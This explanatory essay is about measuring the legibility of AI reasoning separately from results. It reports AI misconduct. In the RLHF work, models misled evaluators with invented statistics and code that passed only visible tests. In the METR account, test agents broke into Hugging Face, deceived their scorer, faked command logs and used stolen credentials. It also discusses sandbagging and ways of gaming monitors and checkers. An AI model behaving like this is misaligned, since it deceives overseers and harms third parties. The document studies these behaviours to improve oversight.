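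AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers for this analysis. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models they cover are likely to be weaker than current ones. A stronger model gives correct advice more often, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for people to spot.

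### Training a model to win approval

An explanation can also become more convincing because developers rewarded the model for convincing people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. The ratings are meant to reflect quality, but a wrong answer that looks right can earn a high rating.

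*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this training on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version on people's judgements of such arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

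Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training, and both earned more for correct judgements. The table shows what changed after the training. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct.

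| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | little or none | little or none | little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

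In the first reading test, evaluators made more mistakes after the training than they would have by guessing at random. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Before the training, the reading model often revealed its errors by contradicting itself or inventing irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. A reader checking the arguments for gaps would have found fewer, although the answers were no more likely to be right.

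The programs became more convincing because they passed the few tests that evaluators ran themselves, often while failing others. Evaluators relied on these tests because the programs were harder to read. One program passed all its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program the model had written before the training.

The programming reward was cruder than ordinary human feedback because it depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues defend it by showing that it agreed with evaluators almost as well as they agreed with each other. When they rewarded models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests the harm came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

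The result dates from 2024, and the models were small, with about seven billion parameters. The evaluators were also short of time, and experts with more time might have caught more mistakes. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models extensively on math and programming problems whose answers a program can check, which is closer to rewarding correctness. But no program can check whether a business plan or legal advice is good. Where developers still rely on people's ratings, they may face the same problem with models that argue much better.

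### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check the whole argument as well as the answer. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, earlier results or stated assumptions. The proof's style doesn't affect the result, and a person can rely on that result without understanding the proof.

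Experts still need to check ordinary written proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presents an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledges that the proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, the company released solutions to ten other problems, produced by an early version of its model Astra. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated every argument into Lean.

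Somebody still has to read the statement that the Lean proof is meant to establish. Suppose a model has to show that every number of a certain kind is even, but it defines that kind so that no number qualifies. Lean would accept the proof, because no number could be a counterexample. People therefore need to be able to understand the definitions and the final statement, even if they can't follow the proof. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but in advanced mathematics a reader may need years of training to see that a definition is slightly wrong.

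Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that experts who read the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent research without properly citing it. This contradicted OpenAI's first announcement, which claimed that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. The experts could discover this because the paper's arguments were in ordinary mathematical language. Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, which they can't learn from a certificate of correctness.

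### Reading agents' reasoning after an incident

No program can prove why an AI agent acted as it did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to work out the agents' motives from what they had written.

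Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data, but they could not run new experiments on the main model involved.

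The agents' written reasoning explained behaviour that would otherwise have looked pointless. The tasks in their test required them to attack software in a specified way and retrieve a code as proof. Many were impossible, but the agents soon worked out how to generate the codes without completing the tasks, and OpenAI's scoring system would have accepted those codes. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how it worked.

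The investigators used AI to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several. Ninety-seven seemed to want information about the scorer or access to it, 89 solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 to help other agents. About 60% appeared to be mainly after the scorer, and about 30% mainly after solutions or transcripts. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate, and that nobody had time to check the labels in detail.

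The agents' behaviour gives some independent support for this account. They could already generate the codes, so stealing answers would have gained them little. One leading agent also told others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the software in its test, and it seemed to lose interest when they found none. (Its transcript ended soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of computing budget.)

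The investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, but this absence is weaker evidence than what the agents did write, because the hint experiments show that a model can act on something without mentioning it. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts they faked the record of some of their commands, apparently as small trials of the technique. They showed no similar interest in altering their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the models had not learned to worry about a scorer reading their reasoning.

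Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on this model, and its reports often adopted the point of view of the agent they described. For example, one report did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description. The investigators didn't notice the model lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

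The investigators also worked within limits agreed with OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* at the forum LessWrong wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

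## How can legibility be measured separately from the quality of results?

METR's investigators could read what OpenAI's agents had written, but they had no record of the agents' true motives to check their interpretation against. Researchers can measure how well an overseer understands an agent only if they know the right answer themselves. Even then, a single score may not show whether the agent is good at its task, easy to check or just cheap to run. It is safer to score results, the overseer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and cost separately.

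### Two systems and a checker

Suppose two AI systems answer the same 100 questions. A checker reads each solution and accepts or rejects it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Right answers that the checker accepts | 72 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | 10 (50%) | 4 (10%) |

A gets better results, but the checker catches only half of its errors, compared with 90% of B's. Suppose people use only the accepted answers, and each right answer gains them 1 unit while each wrong one costs them *k* units. A is then worth 72 − 10*k* and B is worth 54 − 4*k*. B is better when

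54 − 4*k* > 72 − 10*k*,

which simplifies to 6*k* > 18, or *k* > 3. So B is the better system once an error costs more than three times what a right answer gains. A bad film recommendation probably costs less than that, and a wrong drug dose far more. Above 13.5, even B's accepted answers do more harm than good, and people should use neither system.

Without the checker, A would be worth 80 − 20*k* and B 60 − 40*k*, so A would be better whatever the penalty for an error. B has an advantage only if somebody reads its solutions, which takes time. With the checker and a *k* of 5, A is worth 22 units and B is worth 34, so the advantage disappears if the extra work of writing and checking B's solutions is worth 12 units.

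The threshold is also calculated from very few errors. If the checker had accepted seven of B's wrong answers instead of four, B would be better only when *k* was above 6. A real comparison would need many more than 100 questions.

OpenAI's monitorability score multiplies the two rates at which a monitor judges correctly. The same calculation here would give 0.45 for A and 0.81 for B. This score describes the checker's success well but leaves out the 20 extra questions that A got right.

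A low score also doesn't show what went wrong. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor can fail because the relevant information is missing or because it is there but the monitor can't understand it. To find out which, a researcher could add the missing steps to some solutions and see whether the checker improves. A second checker could also judge the answers without seeing the solutions. If she does as well as the first checker, he probably relied on his own knowledge of the subject and got little from the written solutions.

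### Robots that show what they are reaching for

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a formula for measuring the legibility of a robot's movements separately from their efficiency. A movement is legible if someone watching can quickly and confidently tell what the robot is reaching for, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. This kind of legibility is narrower than legible reasoning, because the movement reveals the robot's goal but not why the robot chose it.

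Suppose two bottles stand close together and a robot has to pick up the one on the right. The predictable movement is straight towards it, but for much of the way the robot could be reaching for either bottle. If the hand first swings out to the right, the robot's goal becomes clear sooner, although the path is longer.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to be efficient. They start with a path cost, *C*, which might measure the length of a movement. For each possible goal, they add the cost of the movement so far to the lowest cost of finishing it, then subtract the lowest cost of reaching that goal from the start. The result is the extra cost, *e*, that the robot would have incurred if that were its goal. If an observer starts out thinking that both bottles are equally likely, the probability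 of the right-hand one is

exp(−*e*ᵣ) / [exp(−*e*ᵣ) + exp(−*e*ₗ)],

where *e*ᵣ and *e*ₗ are the extra costs for the right and left bottles. If a straight movement has so far cost nothing extra for the right bottle and 1 unit extra for the left, the probability is 73%. If a curved movement has cost 0.5 extra for the right and 2.5 for the left, it is 88%. The curve is less efficient for both goals, but the gap between them is wider.

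The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, and early moments count for more:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*.

Here *T* is how long the movement takes and *P*(*t*) is the probability of the true goal at time *t*. As a rough illustration, if three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a straight movement with probabilities of 50%, 60% and 90% scores 0.60. A curved movement with probabilities of 70%, 90% and 95% scores 0.81.

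The score does not include the path cost, so the designer has to decide how much to care about each. One way is to choose the movement with the highest value of

legibility − *λC*,

where *λ* is how much legibility the designer would give up to reduce the cost by one unit. If the straight movement costs 10 and the curved one 12, the curve wins as long as *λ* is below about 0.10.

The researchers tested legibility and predictability on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned more points for faster correct answers. On this second task, movements designed to be legible scored an average of 6.75, compared with 5.73 for predictable movements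 and 2.5 for random guessing. On the first task, predictable movements were rated an average of 0.8 points higher for matching expectations. Both effects were statistically small.

The second result did not hold for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each described a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other bottle, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and these observers did not agree.

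Another weakness of the formula is that it uses only the difference between the extra costs. If a wild detour had an extra cost of 50 units for the right bottle and 60 for the left, the formula would give a probability of more than 99.9% that the robot was reaching for the right one. A person might decide that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore put an upper limit on the path cost. They call the movements within this limit a trust region, because the formula is only reliable there.

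To find the limit, the researchers showed 297 people the moving dot, each at one of seven cost limits. People identified the goal better as the cost limit rose from the minimum to 40, but raising it further, up to 320, did not help. The expected decline at high limits did not appear, because most people who saw the most exaggerated movement either guessed at once or waited until the end. In a follow-up, the researchers showed 90 people only the first half of each movement. People were less confident at 320 than at 40, and more inclined to think that the robot's goal was neither bottle. Had the researchers followed the formula, they would have kept exaggerating the movement further.

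Legible movement may also improve results. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that it seemed to help people and a robot work together on a physical task, and that people found the robot more comfortable to work with. The thesis also applies the same mathematics to deception. If a designer replaces the true goal in the formula with the wrong bottle, the robot will move in a way that misleads the observer.

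### Judging forecasters by their reasoning or their accuracy

An employer can also score reasoning and results separately, and has to decide which to reward. People answer for how they reached a decision under process accountability, and for how it turned out under outcome accountability. Judging people by outcomes may punish them for bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how politicians blame agencies for missing threats and for raising false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They argue that this "accountability ping-pong" encourages symbolic changes rather than real reform.

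Judging people by process protects them from bad luck, but may encourage them to follow rules that no longer work. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) call this excessive conformity in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, and contrast it with the opposite mistake of straying too far from the rules.

Most laboratory studies had favoured process accountability over outcome accountability, which seemed to make people think in less complex ways and stick with failing investments. But in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out that these experiments usually lasted a single session and used stable tasks in which good methods led fairly reliably to good results. They cite as an exception a 1999 flight simulation in which pilots who answered for outcomes became better at improvising when conditions changed.

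Chang and colleagues ran a longer test in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy or both equally. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

Everyone first took the same training, which taught them, for example, to look up how often similar events had happened before. According to *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), this training had improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in the tournaments, so the people judged on process were following advice that worked.

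Half of a forecaster's process score came from other trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well the writer had applied the training. The other half measured how often the forecaster did things that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts, linking to sources and clicking on news stories.

The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible answer. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst scores 2, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows the error of each group's average forecast and how often other forecasters changed their predictions after reading one of the group's comments.

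| What forecasters answered for | Error (lower is better) | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people held accountable for their reasoning wrote more persuasive comments but made worse forecasts. Their disadvantage in accuracy grew over the ten months, which a single laboratory session could not have shown. For individual forecasters, the gap was much smaller, at 0.018, and on another measure of error it was indistinguishable from zero. Individuals held accountable for both reasoning and accuracy were about as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

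Measuring whether readers become more accurate is better than measuring persuasion alone, because persuasion is only useful if it improves accuracy. When readers changed their forecasts, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the comment. Process accountability therefore helped by persuading more readers, without increasing how much they improved on average. Some of the improvement might have come from recent news that readers noticed when they returned to a question.

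The groups also received different feedback. People held accountable for accuracy got their accuracy scores about three times a month. Those held accountable for reasoning got monthly process scores and received a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only at the end, although they learned how each question turned out and could have worked out their errors themselves. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from this feedback rather than from what people were held accountable for.

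In another comparison, forecasters who were not held accountable had an error of 0.411, against 0.282 for a group held accountable for accuracy. Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups were not well matched. The forecasters who were not held accountable also received no training or feedback, so the difference is weak evidence about accountability.

Accountability may improve accuracy less on other kinds of task. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, found that accountability generally did not improve judgements about highly random or politically charged questions, and sometimes made them worse.

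### Laying out the evidence in steps

Intelligence agencies have tried to improve analysts' reasoning by prescribing its form. After the September 2001 attacks and the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required analysts to use structured analytic techniques, which break a judgement into explicit steps. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, observe that there is little evidence on how analysts apply such techniques or whether the techniques work.

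The Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is one of the best-known structured analytic techniques. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. She adds up only the negative ratings and favours the hypothesis with the fewest points against it.

A supervisor can easily follow these steps, but they can lead to odd conclusions. Suppose four of five pieces of evidence strongly support one hypothesis and the fifth strongly contradicts it, so its ratings are 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2. A rival hypothesis has almost no evidence either way, with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the rival higher because its lowest rating is −1 rather than −2. ACH also doesn't require the analyst to consider how likely each hypothesis was to begin with.

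David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested ACH in 2018 on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to take ACH training before the test and use it there, while the others took the training afterwards. The analysts read about a captured man who belonged to one of four invented tribes. They learned the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a particular language) were in each, and which of these the man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

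The researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, treating the characteristics as independent. They also asked the analysts how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, and compared the answers with a statistical measure of usefulness.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
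| Correlation between rated and calculated usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising useful evidence, but their conclusions were no more accurate. A supervisor who graded the analysts on how they rated the evidence would have scored the ACH group far higher. Analysts who rated the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities if they had not used ACH, but there was almost no such connection in the ACH group. The technique may have taught people to assess evidence without helping them to combine it.

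With only 25 people in each group, ACH might still have a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the average error runs from a reduction of 0.02 to an increase of 0.11. The analysts were also fairly inexperienced, averaging 14 months in the job, and their evidence was unusually clean. The instructions told them to assume that the man had taken a truth serum. Karvetski and Mandel (2023) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier tests of ACH had also relied on figures that participants could assume were accurate.

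Other experiments have not been much more encouraging. One from 2008 found that ACH made people less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they were not professional analysts. In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested the version taught to Britain's intelligence agencies and found no statistically significant reduction in this bias.

A simple correction worked better than ACH in Mandel and colleagues' experiment, and it didn't require analysts to explain their reasoning any better. If an analyst gave probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each. Such corrections reduced the average error of all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging everyone's corrected probabilities reduced it to 0.09, although averaging also made random guesses look much more accurate.

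These comparisons measured analysts' judgements, not whether another analyst could find mistakes in their work. An ACH table might still help a reviewer find mistakes, even if it doesn't improve its author's judgement. Researchers could test this by asking reviewers to judge conclusions with and without the tables and counting the errors they catch.

### How people can game or misread the scores

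Any of the three scores can improve while the agent gets worse at what its users want. The easiest way for an agent to inflate its results score is to choose easy questions. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the groups' forecasts on the same questions and adjusting for question difficulty when they compared individuals.

Rankings can also encourage exaggeration. The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts on average. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 if they say so and 0.60 if they claim to be certain. But the exaggerator has a 70% chance of beating everyone who gave the honest answer to that question, so exaggerating may be worth the risk if only the top place matters. Researchers can make it less attractive by paying forecasters for average accuracy over many questions.

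An agent can raise the checker's score by making its mistakes more obvious. Suppose system A replaced 20 of its right answers, 18 of which the checker would have accepted, with nonsense. The checker would now accept 54 of A's 60 remaining right answers (still 90%) and reject 30 of its 40 wrong ones. The share of errors caught would rise from 50% to 75%, even though A had become much less useful, as its lower results score would show.

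Scores for the form of reasoning are especially easy to game. A forecaster can add links without reading them, and a speaker could raise their Discourse Quality Index score by adding arguments they know to be false. Chang and colleagues told forecasters roughly how the process scores worked but not which behaviours they counted. This made gaming harder, but forecasters could not check how the researchers were judging them. In every group in the study, people who followed the training guidelines more were more accurate, yet rewarding people for following them did not produce the best forecasts. Perhaps diligent people both followed the guidelines and forecast well, and rewarding the visible behaviour did not make anyone more diligent.

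Chance can mislead researchers even when nobody is gaming a score, as OpenAI found when ordinary variation in a model's answers looked like hidden sandbagging. A company that publishes 400 pages of unsorted records puts little effort into explaining itself, but its readers have to sort through them. The effort score should therefore include the time of everyone involved. Researchers should also record how long the checkers had, because a checker with 45 seconds may accept errors that she would find in ten minutes.

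### A randomised design

Most experiments either change only who sees the reasons or change several things at once. A better design would vary separately whether an overseer reads an agent's reasons and whether she learns its results. It needs a task with clear outcomes within weeks, such as forecasting. The researchers would recruit and train all participants in the same way and randomly assign them to one of four groups. The figures in the table are invented to show how the results might look.

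| | Overseer does not learn the results | Overseer learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons stay private | 70% right | 74% right |
| Overseer reads the reasons | 67% right | 78% right |

The overseer would decide each person's bonus, and participants would know from the start what she could see. Everyone would receive the same kind of private feedback on their own accuracy, so the groups would differ only in what the overseer knew. Chang and colleagues could not fully separate these factors.

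In this invented example, disclosing reasons lowers accuracy by 3 points when the overseer does not learn the results and raises it by 4 when she does. This would fit the case of the art collector's adviser, who had less reason to hide his doubts if a laboratory later tested enough of the paintings. Researchers who averaged the two columns would find an improvement of only half a point and might conclude that disclosure makes no difference.

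Everyone in the first four groups should write down their reasons, including those whose reasons stay private, so that the comparison shows the effect of having a reader separately from the effect of writing. A fifth group that wrote nothing would show whether writing itself helps or harms. It would also be worth having people in some groups write before they settle on an answer and people in others write afterwards, as Tetlock and colleagues did.

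To produce the checker's score, new reviewers would judge whether each answer was right before the outcome was known, without being told which group it came from. Some would see the reasons and others only the answer. With the writers' permission, the reviewers could also read the private reasons, which would show whether people write more or less clearly when they expect an overseer to read their work. The researchers would also record how long everyone spent writing and reading.

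The experiment would need about 800 people in total across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average disclosure effect of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need more than 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between disclosure's effect with visible results and its effect without them. The experiment should also run for months, because the gap between Chang and colleagues' groups widened over time.

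Developers could use a similar design with AI systems by training copies of the same model. They would vary whether the grader reads the model's written reasoning and whether the reward depends on the true answer or only on the grader's opinion. They would repeat each kind of training several times, since two runs can differ by chance. They would also keep some test questions out of training, including some that make cheating easy, and leave the reasoning on those questions ungraded. If a model's reasoning looked clean to its usual grader but new monitors missed more cheating on the test questions, the training had probably taught it to produce reasoning that satisfies the grader.
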